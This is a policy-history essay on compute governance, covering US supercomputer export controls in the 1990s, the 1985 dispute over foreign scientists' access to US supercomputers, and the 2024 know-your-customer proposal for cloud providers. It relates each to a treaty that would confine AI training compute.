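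Some monitoring did take place. The Next Platform, a trade publication, interviewed Zaphiris Christidis, an IBM engineer who worked on weather supercomputers in Beijing. The export license for one of them required an American citizen to check the logs, so every three months Christidis sorted the jobs by user and application and wrote a report for IBM to pass to the government. Nothing ever looked suspicious, but he pointed out that nobody misusing the machine would give a file an incriminating name. Logs can show who ran a job and for how long, but to learn its purpose, a reader largely has to trust the label or examine the program.

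Remote access made supercomputer use harder to control. When officials debated the sale of a Cray supercomputer to Israeli universities, the company argued that a bomb designer would not risk exposing secret data on an open network. An American official who opposed the sale replied that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access", according to *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* by the Wisconsin Project, an arms-control research group. BIS later adopted a compromise in its *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, which told exporters to identify every group of remote users. A company whose staff could run only certain business software needed one security plan, while users with full access might need a signed addendum for each site.

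Security plans have outlived the MTOPS measure. The regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile still required them for exports of high-performance computers in August 2026.

### Thresholds that followed the market

The conditions remained in the regulations, but they could cover fewer and fewer computers because presidents kept raising the thresholds. The table shows the level above which a civilian buyer in a tier 3 country, such as a Chinese weather service, needed a license. The dates are when the changes were announced.

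| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | – |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

Over the whole period the threshold rose 27-fold:

190,000 ÷ 7,000 ≈ 27, or 4.8 doublings in 72 months

That is one doubling every 15 months. The pace quickened towards the end:

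190,000 ÷ 28,000 ≈ 6.8, or 2.8 doublings in 16 months

After August 2000 the threshold doubled about every six months. The limit for military buyers rose even more, increasing 95-fold in six years. It started at 2,000 MTOPS, rose to 6,500 in early 2000 and merged with the civilian limit that August.

Officials set the limits by following the computer market. In August 2000 they expected a computer with eight processors, rated at 26,000 MTOPS, to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. The 190,000 limit matched a popular server design with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. The Clinton administration told Congress in 1999 that computers at every level had significant military uses, but that it was raising the limits because it could no longer control machines that were so widely available.

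The growing speed of ordinary desktop computers created pressure to raise the licensing limits. In 2004, McLoughlin and Fergusson rated most new desktops at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. All of these would have exceeded the 1996 limit for military buyers in tier 3, and many would have exceeded the limit for civilian buyers. If the limits had not been raised, a Chinese office buying American PCs might have needed an export license for each machine.

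By 1999, consumer products had started to exceed export limits. Motorola rated its G4 processor, which Apple used in desktop computers, at 2,469 MTOPS, above the military limit then in force. In April 2000, news agencies reported that Japan would require export approval under its own rules for Sony's PlayStation 2 because its graphics hardware might help guide missiles. Sony began selling the console in the United States that October.

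### The dispute over whether control was possible

The 1996 relaxation was based mainly on a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Stanford University. In it, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart concluded in 1995 that governments could no longer control computers of up to 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS, and would be unable to control those of up to 7,000 by 1997. They cited practical factors such as the machines' size and price, the number sold, the use of resellers and how easily an owner could add processors. Owners began replacing a model about two years after its launch, and the manufacturer might then lose track of the old machines. Tracking them would cost more than government and industry were willing to pay.

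GAO found this unproven. The study did not estimate what tracking would cost, and its cut-offs were vague: the number of units at which a model became hard to track could be anything from 200 to several thousand. Officials could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS if everything below 4,000 was beyond control. The researchers had not assessed what countries such as China could do with the computers, although the government had asked them to. Goodman told GAO that the government did not collect enough data for that.

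GAO also examined the supply of computers from other countries. American companies dominated the world market, their foreign subsidiaries had to follow American rules, and Japan and Germany had similar controls. In a companion report, also called *Export Controls* (1998), GAO wrote that American exporters could not name a sale in tier 3 that they had lost to a foreign competitor. China, India and Russia made their own supercomputers, but these were few and of lower quality.

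The Commerce Department replied that looking at foreign suppliers was a "Cold War concept". It argued that in a global market, a Chinese buyer did not need a Japanese manufacturer if it could get American machines through a reseller. This objection is reasonable, but the department's only evidence for it was the Stanford study. That study's technology forecast was at least roughly right. In 1999 a server with eight of Intel's Pentium III Xeon processors reached 8,983 MTOPS. However, it had been on the market only since that summer, and GAO doubted that it was common enough to be uncontrollable.

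The relaxation cut the number of licenses the Commerce Department approved for high-performance computers from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997, while exports of these computers rose from 301 to 3,330. Only 220 of the 3,967 machines sold between January 1996 and September 1997 went to tier 3 countries. Officials saw more of the trade once exporters had to give notice. They approved 4,092 computers for tier 3 countries between November 1997 and August 1999, including 1,924 for China, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). GAO estimated that 141 of these computers, or 3.4 percent, might be going to military or other sensitive users, and more than half of the 141 were for India.

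The military harm these computers could do depended on what else the buyer had. An Energy Department study of June 1998 concluded that supercomputers would help China's nuclear program most, especially if a treaty banned test explosions, because simulations could then partly replace tests. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their nuclear tests that May, which gave them data for simulations. Russia already had plenty of test data and would gain less. A country building its first simple bomb could manage with personal computers. GAO found no official assessment of how particular countries would use the machines for conventional, chemical or biological weapons.

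The controls therefore targeted computers that mattered mostly to states with established weapons programs. They are a poor precedent for MIRI's treaty, which responds to the fear that enough computing power might be dangerous no matter who has it.

### Clusters of cheap machines

In 1998 GAO criticized the government for saying, without evidence, that supercomputers were uncontrollable. Its emphasis had changed by 2000, when *Export Controls* concluded that the licensing system was ineffective because it controlled individual machines, and buyers could connect many uncontrolled ones into a cluster. Software splits a calculation among the computers in a cluster, which exchange results over a network.

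Engineers had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit of 28,000. The fastest mass-market processors of August 2000 reached up to 4,000 MTOPS, so a 70,000-MTOPS cluster needed at least 18 of them, and more in practice because a cluster is slower than the sum of its processors. Clemson University and the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, a tier 3 country, both had clusters. Officials at Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, said that people in China and India knew how to build them.

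A cluster was not a full substitute for a supercomputer. The same officials said that running a cluster was harder than building one. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. Clusters also lost time on problems whose parts constantly depend on each other, because the data had to cross a slow network. But the controls could do little more than impose these inconveniences, and a weapons program could tolerate them.

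Owners could also upgrade a single machine after buying it. In *Made in America?*, the Wisconsin Project describes a computer that IBM installed in India under a license in 1994. In 1997 IBM quadrupled its speed through two upgrades without applying for a new license. GAO discussed rating each computer by the highest speed it could reach with every processor slot full. That would have accounted for such upgrades but not for clusters.

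MTOPS was also failing as a measure, because it depended heavily on processor clock speed and ignored how quickly data moved between the processor, the memory and other machines. Two computers with the same rating could differ in real performance by a factor of two. In April 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which counts additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. It also deleted the special section of its rules for high-performance computers (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). Today's TPP measure for AI chips has a similar gap, because it leaves out memory.

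### Gains and costs

The early controls probably slowed the Soviet bloc. A joint study by the American and Russian academies of sciences found in 1991 that Russian manufacturers could not yet match Intel's 386 processor, which was in almost every American desktop. McLoughlin and Fergusson see the poor state of Soviet technology as evidence of CoCom's effect. But central planning would have held the industry back anyway, and nobody has separated the effects of the two.

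After the Cold War, the gains were smaller and came mostly from enforcement in known cases. After two years of negotiations, Russia moved IBM's computers from the weapons laboratory to a new civilian computing center. A Chinese military institute returned a computer that a Sun Microsystems distributor had sold it without a license. But officials learned of the Silicon Graphics sale because a minister boasted about it, so they may well have missed others.

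The controls' effect on India is disputed. Cray applied in 1990 to sell the country another supercomputer, and the deal collapsed in 1993 after India had built its own. Industry groups called this a disaster that created a competitor. Supporters of the controls answered that the delay had slowed India's secret nuclear weapons work. Johnston reports both claims, but neither side measured the effect. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

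Estimates of the cost to American companies also differ. The Council on Competitiveness, a pro-trade group, claimed that the controls remaining after 1993 reduced sales by $640 million and employment by 12,240 jobs. GAO's finding that exporters had lost no tier 3 sales to foreign rivals came after the 1996 relaxation, so both could be true. By 2004 the direct burden was small. Companies applied for licenses to sell China $35 million of computer equipment, technology and software that year, while computer exports to the country totaled $780 million. Delay may have been a bigger problem than refusal. A Sun Microsystems executive complained in 1994 that the company's products had an average life of only 18 months, and a long review could use up much of that.

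### How far the precedent applies to AI chips

Today's controls on AI chips have similar aims. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, it cited nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles and surveillance. The main reason to expect a better result is the supply chain. American companies dominated supercomputers in the 1990s as well, but many of the machines used the same mass-produced processors as office computers, and the United States let civilian buyers in China and Russia import most of those processors without a license. AI chips are a separate and much more expensive product, and TSMC makes most of the advanced ones.

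That makes clustering a weaker threat to limits on the largest training runs. Based on MIRI's estimate of what home computers can do, it would take 60,000 to 200,000 of them to replace a cluster of 20,000 H100s, not counting time lost to slow connections. Clustering is still a problem at the lower end, as it was in the 1990s, because a university computer room could hold enough home computers to match the treaty's limit of 16 H100s.

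Concentrated production also does little to control chips after their first sale. The Stanford researchers thought a computer model became hard to track somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. Manufacturers have sold millions of AI chips, and smugglers have already brought many into China. Compulsory registration from the factory onwards might solve this for new chips. The 1990s controls had no such registration and relied on exporters' records, in which GAO found resellers listed as the final users.

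The practice of raising thresholds as computers improved is the part of export licensing least applicable to confinement. Export controls were meant to keep rivals behind, and they could still do that if rivals were allowed to buy last year's computers. A confinement threshold depends on how much computing is dangerous, which does not increase when chips get cheaper and may fall as algorithms improve. If a government raised a limit of 16 H100s as quickly as the United States raised its limits between 1996 and 2002, the limit would reach about 430 after six years. At half their top speed, that many H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size MIRI wants to ban, in 27 days.

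## The 1985 plan to control who could use American supercomputers

Export licenses covered supercomputers that left the United States. In 1985, Reagan administration officials wanted to control who could log in to supercomputers inside the country, mainly to keep out visiting scientists and students from communist countries. They did not propose to move the machines or to stop Americans from buying more.

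The question became urgent because far more people were about to get access to supercomputers. Early that year the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research, said it would spend $200 million on supercomputer centers at Cornell, Princeton, the University of Illinois and the University of California at San Diego. Few academics had used a supercomputer before, because each cost more than $10 million, according to the New York Times report *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers* (1985). The centers would do no classified work, and thousands of researchers would share them, many over networks from other campuses.

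### The agreement with Japan

The administration also faced pressure from abroad. In March 1984 a committee of federal agencies, the Senior Interagency Group on Technology Transfer, decided to seek the supercomputer agreement with Japan. The State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a declassified set of memos and minutes, describes the result. Both countries would sell supercomputers abroad only if the buyer promised to keep "COCOM proscribed nationals" off them. These were citizens of the communist states to which CoCom members restricted exports, including the Soviet Union, its Warsaw Pact allies and China. American officials saw no point in denying the Soviet Union a supercomputer if its scientists could run the same programs on one in a third country.

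West Germany also took part, and the governments kept the arrangement secret. Japan enforced it at home, and by August 1985 had turned down about three dozen visa applications on these grounds. The United States had no such rule for machines on its own soil, so a French laboratory buying a Cray would have had to turn away a Polish chemist whom an American university could accept. When this came up in talks with Japan, American negotiators said they were reviewing the matter and planned to act soon.

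William Schneider Jr., the under secretary of state who chaired the committee, told the other agencies that they now needed a domestic "functional equivalent" of the international rules, or the rules would not last. The agreement lasted for years, though nobody announced a domestic equivalent. McLoughlin and Fergusson list revisions to it in 1986, 1990 and 1994. The serious dispute they record was over export limits, which the United States loosened on its own in 1993. Japan protested and loosened its limits by less.

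### Sixty-five machines

A working group under Schneider's committee counted 109 American-made supercomputers worldwide, excluding the Defense Department's. Of the 65 in the United States, government agencies had 29, private companies 30 and universities six. Most of the companies kept their machines for their own use, but two of the 30 were for rent to any customer. The four NSF centers would add to these numbers. Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers*, from December 1985, gives a higher worldwide total of about 145, probably in large part because it includes Japanese models.

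There were so few supercomputers that nobody had to search for hidden ones. Officials worried about who used them, fearing, as they did with exports, that the machines would help with weapons design and code-breaking. Schneider's memo to the committee added anti-submarine warfare and missile defense research to these concerns. Intelligence officials also worried that visitors would gain the experience that Soviet computer scientists lacked. As far as American experts knew, the Soviet Union had no supercomputers.

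There was little evidence of actual harm. Schneider wrote that scientists from proscribed countries had already spent hundreds of hours using American supercomputers, which some officials considered more than enough for significant military work. But the memo cited no case of anyone doing such work. The Energy Department and the White House science office told the August meeting that nobody had briefed them on the threat and that the facts were not well developed. The minutes note, however, that the Energy Department had helped negotiate the agreement with Japan.

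### Three options

The working group proposed a separate rule for the government's own computers, a flat ban on users from proscribed countries. An attached draft policy would have denied these users passwords and forbidden direct links to their countries' computer networks. The draft applied to "non-resident aliens", so a Soviet émigré who had settled permanently in the United States could presumably still log in. All the agencies except the two doubters supported the ban, and Schneider postponed the decision until the doubters had visited the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for a briefing.

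There were three options for universities and companies. The first was another flat ban, this time enforced by consular officers, who would refuse a visa or write a restriction into it. The working group liked this because it matched what Japan was doing, left no loophole and put the work on the government instead of on universities. It also expected the ban to affect few people. But communist governments might retaliate against American scientists working in their countries, and the ban would end harmless joint projects along with dangerous ones. The immigration service and the FBI would also have to watch the visitors most likely to try to use a supercomputer despite the ban. That would be hardest at commercial services renting out computer time, which knew their customers less well than universities knew their users.

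The second option kept the ban but let the government grant exceptions case by case. The officials saw little advantage in it beyond its appeal to academics. Applications would queue for government review, universities would resent the wait, and the centers would still have to do much of the paperwork required under the third option.

That third option was monitored access, which the officials called "indirect access". A visiting chemist from Warsaw, for example, could have a program run on an American supercomputer if the work was basic science with no bearing on security and somebody had screened the program first. Joint research could continue, and the centers, and perhaps the government, would learn much more from the screening about what foreign users were doing. But the working group expected a very complicated bureaucracy and a greater risk of misuse. Decisions about access and enforcement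 would almost certainly fall to the managers of the computer centers, who the group assumed would be uncomfortable making them. Managers would also have to police remote users.

Monitored access had considerable merit on security grounds. Schneider's own memo reported apparent agreement that visitors would be unlikely to do military work if they thought someone was watching. The most important objection was probably diplomatic. However well the screening worked, Washington could not let Illinois run a screened program for a Soviet visitor and keep forbidding a French center to do the same. The working group wrote that full restrictions on foreign sales would then become "impossible".

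The committee met on August 12, 1985 but did not settle on a policy. It agreed to send a team to several universities with the flat ban as an opening position and to return to the question in September. It put the NSF centers in the same group as private machines so that universities would not have to run two systems of control.

The officials agreed on some voluntary precautions, such as locked rooms and passwords, but not on how to handle remote terminals. The working group wanted physical security for every terminal connected to a supercomputer. NSF replied that there were far too many terminals for that and suggested better security on the "front end" computers, the smaller machines that pass users' jobs to a supercomputer. The committee asked the working group to reconsider.

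### The universities refuse to sign

By the time of that meeting, Cornell, Princeton and Illinois had already refused a clause that NSF had put in the contracts for the new centers. The clause closed the centers to citizens of Warsaw Pact countries and China. San Diego accepted it, but a private company that would operate the center had negotiated that contract. Physics Today's *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses*, from September 1985, says NSF added the clause on its own, knowing that a national policy was coming. NSF officials told the New York Times that the wording had come from the Defense Department.

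NSF then offered a weaker clause, under which each center would follow whatever national policy the government eventually adopted. San Diego and the Princeton center accepted, though Princeton reserved the right to pull out if the policy infringed on academic freedom. Cornell and Illinois objected even to this clause, and NSF dropped it for both after some letters and visits. NSF's general counsel, Charles Herz, noted that NSF would still have to enforce a policy signed by the president.

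The universities objected on principle, because these centers did only open research, and they also objected to having to enforce the restrictions. Robert Rosenzweig, president of the Association of American Universities, opposed making faculties "the policemen of advanced technology" (Sanger, *Curb on Campus Computers*, New York Times, 1985). Universities had resisted this role before. In 1981 the State Department asked Harvard and other universities to monitor visiting Chinese students, and Harvard refused (*Research Battle Leads to Policy Flip*, The Harvard Crimson, 1985). The next year Stanford canceled a Soviet robotics expert's visit rather than enforce the State Department's limits on it. Stanford argued that once the government had let the visitor into the country, it could not expect the university to follow him around.

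So a university that refused on principle to police a visiting scientist could end up excluding the scientist altogether.

In November the American Physical Society became the first professional body to speak out against the plan. Its council accepted that the government could classify information but called limits on open university facilities "an unprecedented intrusion into institutional academic freedom". Administration officials conceded to Sanger that the government had indeed never before tried to set broad rules on foreigners' access to unclassified research or equipment.

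### Was the danger real?

Stephen Bryen, the Defense Department official in charge of technology exports, argued for a ban mostly by comparing access to exports. If the United States would not sell a computer to the Soviet Union, he argued, it made no sense to let Soviet citizens use the same computer in New Jersey. He also said that many visiting scientists from the Warsaw Pact were known or suspected intelligence agents.

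Academics replied that a Soviet weapons designer would hardly reveal a secret project by running it on an American machine. They also doubted that such a person could get enough computer time. Arthur Kusinski, a lawyer at NSF, told Physics Today that supercomputer time was so scarce and costly that the few visitors who got any got very little. This is a decent argument that visitors couldn't run large weapons calculations, but a weaker one that they couldn't gain general experience, which they could get from a small allocation and an innocent project.

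It was also not always clear which projects were innocent. Soviet scientists had privately asked American colleagues for computer time to model the atmosphere after a nuclear war. Many researchers saw this work as a matter of everyone's survival, but Donald Goldstein, a Defense Department official, told Sanger that there was an "obvious spillover" into studying the effects of a nuclear explosion on an American target. Anyone screening programs under the third option would have had to decide cases like this, and reading all of the code might not have been enough to do so.

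How many people were at stake? John Connolly, who ran NSF's supercomputing office, had the State Department's computers check the names of 700 principal investigators, the scientists who lead funded projects. The search found two people the policy might exclude, both Czech citizens. Connolly called this "at most" a 1 percent problem, and the actual figure is lower:

2 ÷ 700 ≈ 0.3 percent

The check probably missed most of the people the Pentagon had in mind, because visiting scholars and graduate students seldom lead projects. It was also weaker evidence against a ban than Connolly wanted. NSF concluded that it made no sense to endanger a valuable program over so few people, but the State Department's working group had listed the small number as a reason for a ban. With so few people affected, a ban would do little direct harm to science but would also prevent little. The stronger objection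 was that a ban would set a precedent. Connolly said scientists feared similar limits at physics laboratories and biotechnology centers, and many machines would be restricted if every one too sensitive to export was also too sensitive for foreign visitors to use.

### Bloch's substitute

On September 27 NSF's director, Erich Bloch, sent Schneider a five-page letter offering a different way to protect the centers. Bloch proposed to control the computers closely and keep records on every user, without excluding anybody by nationality. The directors of the centers had already agreed to these measures.

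The machines would stand in locked rooms with staff on duty around the clock. Users could read the operating manuals, but only the manufacturers would hold the maintenance manuals, which might help someone copy the hardware. Users would need an identification number and a password to run a program, and permission to open another user's files. NSF would receive lists of all users and make them available to intelligence agencies. The centers would measure each person's computing time to the millisecond and report it to NSF and the scientist in charge of the project.

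Bloch thought outsiders were unlikely to break in and was more concerned about approved users doing something unapproved. To catch them, the plan relied on the scarcity of computer time. Most of it would go to research that had passed peer review, and a project leader with a limited allocation would notice if a member of the group used more than the results could explain. Bloch added that "loyal American scientists" would be especially alert if that person came from the Soviet bloc. Students from those countries could do small educational calculations under a professor's supervision.

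Much of this resembled the security plans that Washington demanded from foreign buyers. The main difference was that colleagues and center staff would monitor users instead of an outside inspector. The scheme would have been good at catching someone who used far too much time, but much less good at catching a short military calculation inside a large, legitimate allocation. The usage logs of exported computers had the same weakness. The universities had refused to police a few foreigners, but the center directors now agreed to keep detailed records on everyone and let intelligence agencies see the list of names. The universities seem to have minded this less than the ban.

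### What happened after 1985

While the committee was still debating, President Reagan signed the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) on September 21. It directed agencies to leave the results of fundamental research open as far as possible and to classify any results they needed to control. It also barred restrictions on the "conduct" of unclassified, federally funded research, except as laws provided. A university could have argued that denying a scientist access to a computer was such a restriction. But the directive was mainly about information and did not mention supercomputers, and the exception left room for the export laws on which Bryen relied.

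The Pentagon kept pressing. *U.S. Seeking to Limit Access of Soviets to Computer Data* (Schrage, 1986), published in the Washington Post in May 1986, reported that it had "recently ruled" against letting Soviet scientists use supercomputers in the United States. This ruling cannot have settled the matter for the whole government, and even the Pentagon was divided. That same month its head of research, Donald Hicks, publicly doubted the need for a ban without exceptions, as Robert Park of the American Physical Society pointed out in Physics Today's *Supercomputer access* (1986). Park was answering Howard Greyber, a physicist at the Defense Department who wanted the society's members to vote on its statement. Greyber did not object to Americans running an interesting Soviet calculation for a visitor, but he wanted Soviet-bloc scientists kept away from the machines.

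In January 1987 another interagency panel, led by James Decker of the Energy Department, was still studying the question, according to Physics Today's *Making waves*. A new White House policy on "sensitive" but unclassified data had added to the confusion. Pentagon officials argued that the policy covered NSF's centers, which now numbered five. NSF officials replied that they had transferred ownership of the machines and no longer controlled them.

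By April 1988, NSF had drafted guidelines that would let foreign scientists use American supercomputers and had submitted them to the administration, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard's Coalition Building Pays Off*. That is the last clear record of the dispute, and it is unclear whether anyone approved the guidelines. The broad ban of 1985 seems never to have taken effect at the universities, and the argument probably weakened as the Cold War ended.

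The worry persisted. In 1999 a committee of the House of Representatives warned that Chinese students visiting American universities and federal laboratories that had powerful computers might be working for Chinese intelligence. But the four recommendations on computers that McLoughlin and Fergusson list from its report all concerned exports.

### Access rules under confinement

Confinement would deliberately recreate the situation of 1985, with data center operators replacing the supercomputer center managers. The working group objected to the bureaucracy of monitored access, the burden on managers, and the trouble with remote users. These objections would apply almost unchanged to a licensed data center.

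Remote use would matter far more, though, because confinement depends on it. NSF's approach of guarding the computer that all jobs pass through, rather than the terminals, is also the more practical one for a data center. The data center can then check accounts and count hours without knowing where every user is.

The 1985 proposals were also easier to apply than a confinement rule would be, because they depended on citizenship, which a clerk can check on a passport. Under MIRI's treaty, inspectors would judge the training run itself, whoever asked for it, which is closer to screening the Warsaw chemist's program than to refusing the visa. Confinement would also burden more people. The flat ban would have fallen mainly on a small group of foreign visitors with little say in American politics, and American professors would not have noticed it, but under confinement they would need approval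 as well.

The universities won in 1985 partly because they had an alternative to accepting NSF's terms, and NSF needed their signatures to build its centers. Kusinski acknowledged that a university could turn down the money and pay for its own supercomputer, and that Washington could then do little about who used it, apart from limiting visas. Confinement would remove that alternative, because a university that objected to a licensed data center's terms would be forbidden to buy its own machine.

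## Rules that make cloud companies identify their customers

Under confinement, nearly everyone who needs powerful chips would have to rent them, and the companies that open their accounts would decide, on the government's behalf, who may use the chips. The usual tool for this is a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which requires a company to identify its customers before serving them and to keep records. Banks have followed such rules for decades. The US government drafted one for cloud companies in 2024 but did not finish it.

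### Why regulators look to the cloud company

The case for using KYC to govern AI comes largely from *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). They argue that a government can control rented computing more precisely than chips it has allowed a company to sell, because a provider can limit how much each customer uses and suspend access at any time. Under their proposal, providers would check only customers who rent enough computing to train the most advanced models, keep records on them, and report any who are high-risk. The threshold would change as technology did.

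*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a bigger role for cloud companies. Besides keeping records, they would secure their infrastructure, verify what customers were doing and act against those who broke the rules. They would be regulatory intermediaries, private businesses that apply public rules to their own customers, much as pharmacists check prescriptions. A government can supervise a handful of large cloud companies more easily than thousands of AI developers. The weakness is that cloud companies earn money from the customers they are supposed to turn away.

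### Two executive orders

American policy on identifying cloud customers began as a response to Chinese and Russian hackers, who were renting American servers so that their attacks came from domestic internet addresses, on networks that the National Security Agency may not monitor, according to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*. On January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed an order intended to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers, as the law-firm alert *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021) describes.

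Under President Biden's AI order of October 2023, foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have to check their customers' identities, and providers would have to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Both orders told the Commerce Department to propose regulations instead of imposing duties on cloud companies directly. In January 2024 the department proposed a single rule covering both orders, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

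The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing on which customers can run software they choose. That included free trials, data storage and services that relay internet traffic. The identity checks applied to rentals of any size, so a foreigner renting a web server for a few dollars a month would have faced the same basic procedure as a company renting 10,000 H100s.

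### What the 2024 proposal required

Suppose a Brazilian start-up wanted to rent 1,000 H100s from an American cloud company. The provider would have had to take these steps:

1. Collect the start-up's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses from which it used the account.
2. Work out whether the customer was American. The definition included citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under American law and anyone located in the United States.
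3. Identify each person who owned at least 25 percent of the start-up or had "substantial control" over it. A company with any foreign owner of this kind would not have escaped the checks by registering in the United States.
4. Verify these identities, with documents or by other means, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was.
5. Decide what to do if verification failed. The provider could refuse to open the account, restrict or monitor it while trying again, and eventually close it.
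6. Keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

The ownership test would have missed some people. If five investors each owned 20 percent of the start-up, none would have reached the 25 percent mark, and the provider would have had to find out whether any of them controlled the company in some other way.

If the start-up then trained a large model covered by the order, the provider would have had 15 days to report it. The report would have included the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the customer's measures to protect the model's weights. BIS left the size of a reportable model to a later rule. The start-up would not have needed permission and could have finished a short run before the government read the report. MIRI's treaty would require advance approval for medium-sized runs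 and ban the largest ones.

Foreign resellers would have had to run the same identity checks. An American provider that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. Providers would also have had to certify their programs to the government every year and disclose how many foreign accounts remained unverified. The Commerce Department could have barred particular foreigners, or customers from an entire country, for up to a year, with extensions. Willful violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to 20 years.

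A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it ran an approved program to detect abuse, which would watch for warning signs such as suspicious identity papers or unusual account activity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of US IaaS Providers* (2025) discusses this alternative. Such a program suits the original problem well, since a hacked or fraudulent account may behave strangely even if its paperwork is perfect. Exempt providers would still have had to report large training runs.

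### What a provider can see

From its usage records, a cloud company can estimate the largest training run a customer could have carried out. If the start-up kept its 1,000 H100s for 30 days and ran them at half their top speed, the sum would be:

1,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 2.59 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That exceeds the ceiling in MIRI's treaty but is about a fortieth of the 10²⁶ FLOP at which the 2023 order required developers to report. The provider can work this out without reading the customer's code or data.

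Heim, Fist and colleagues think providers can also tell large-scale training from inference using non-confidential information, most of which they already have. Ansari's figure of 95 percent accuracy supports them, at least for customers who aren't disguising their work. But Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, says a provider can normally see only the amount of computing, the type of chip and the period of use. The provider cannot directly see the customer's training methods or security practices, both of which BIS wanted in the reports.

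Voci therefore proposed a simpler trigger, such as 10²⁶ FLOP within three months. The time limit is meant to exclude customers who pass the total slowly through work other than training. But at half their top speed, 20,000 H100s pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days, so a company serving a popular chatbot on that many chips could trigger a report without training anything. To avoid such false alarms, the provider would need to recognize the type of work as well as count the hours.

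Neither kind of information shows what a model is for, and the user lists and time records of 1985 had the same limitation. A model that designs medicines and one that designs toxins could use the same chips for the same number of weeks. Their code and data would distinguish them, but many customers pay cloud companies to keep those private.

### False identities

The proposal drew nearly 500 comments, according to Friedman in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*. An earlier consultation in 2021 drew 21, and BIS reported that those commenters generally supported checking all prospective customers. In 2024, trade groups whose members would have borne the cost were much more hostile. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) predicted that the checks would do little for national security.

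Their main reason was that criminals lie about who they are. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, lists the obvious methods: stolen payment cards, shell companies and verified accounts bought on the black market. It also mentions Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that used valid accounts and remained inside some victims' systems for at least five years. That example shows how useful stolen logins can be, but it is weak evidence about people who open cloud accounts under real or invented names.

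The objection is strongest for small rentals. Assume, for illustration, that an H100 costs $2 an hour:

20,000 chips × 720 hours × $2 = $28.8 million

16 chips × 175 hours × $2 = $5,600

The first sum pays for a month on a cluster that could train a very large model. That is too much to charge to a stolen credit card, and a provider about to commit 20,000 chips to one customer has its own reasons to find out who is paying. The second sum pays for 7.3 days on 16 H100s, long enough to reach the lowest reporting limit in MIRI's treaty. A fraudster could plausibly cover that with a few stolen cards, or divide the work among several providers. Identity checks are therefore a reasonable way to watch for secret frontier projects, but they would be much less reliable at the scale where the treaty's monitoring begins.

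BSA, a software trade group, and Voci both asked the government to separate the rules on hacking from those on AI. That was sensible, because a single procedure is unlikely to suit both. A hacker needs a cheap server for an hour, while someone training a large model needs thousands of scarce chips for weeks.

### Privacy, lost customers and cost

The proposal was aimed at foreigners, but Americans would have had to identify themselves too because, as ITIF points out, a provider that believed customers' claims to be American would catch no one who was willing to lie. Confinement would make the requirement for residents explicit, because they would be the main users of licensed data centers in their own country.

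These rules would create large stores of personal data. The Consumer Choice Center's *Commerce Comment Letter CCC on Required KYC for Cloud Customers* (2024) warned of breaches involving names, addresses, card numbers and internet addresses, and ITIF expected hackers to target providers for their scans of identity papers. BIS tried to reduce the risk by leaving out national identification numbers and requiring providers to restrict access to the records. Voci argued that reports to the government might also conflict with the Stored Communications Act, which generally forbids cloud companies to disclose customer records without legal process or the customer's consent.

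Critics also expected foreign customers to leave. Voci wrote that cloud companies in other countries generally do not verify identities, and ITIF thought European governments would use the American checks as another reason to favor their own providers. Both arguments are plausible, but neither Voci nor ITIF estimated how many customers would leave. The risk would be smaller under an international agreement like MIRI's, since providers in every member country would have similar duties.

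The burden on small providers is easier to believe. The i2Coalition, which wrote *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), is made up mostly of small and medium-sized businesses, and Voci expected providers to need entirely new compliance teams. BIS would not exempt small companies, because attackers could use them instead, but it offered to let resellers adopt the program of the larger company whose services they sold.

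BIS estimated that the checks would have cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because BIS did not know how many companies it would be regulating. The low estimate assumes 25 providers, and the high one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although BIS thought most of them did not resell cloud computing. The average cost per company is about $11,000 in the low estimate and $93,000 in the high one.

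BIS expected identification, verification and record-keeping to take 20 minutes per customer. For a provider with 100,000 new foreign customers a year, that would be:

100,000 × 20 minutes ≈ 33,000 hours, or about 17 full-time employees

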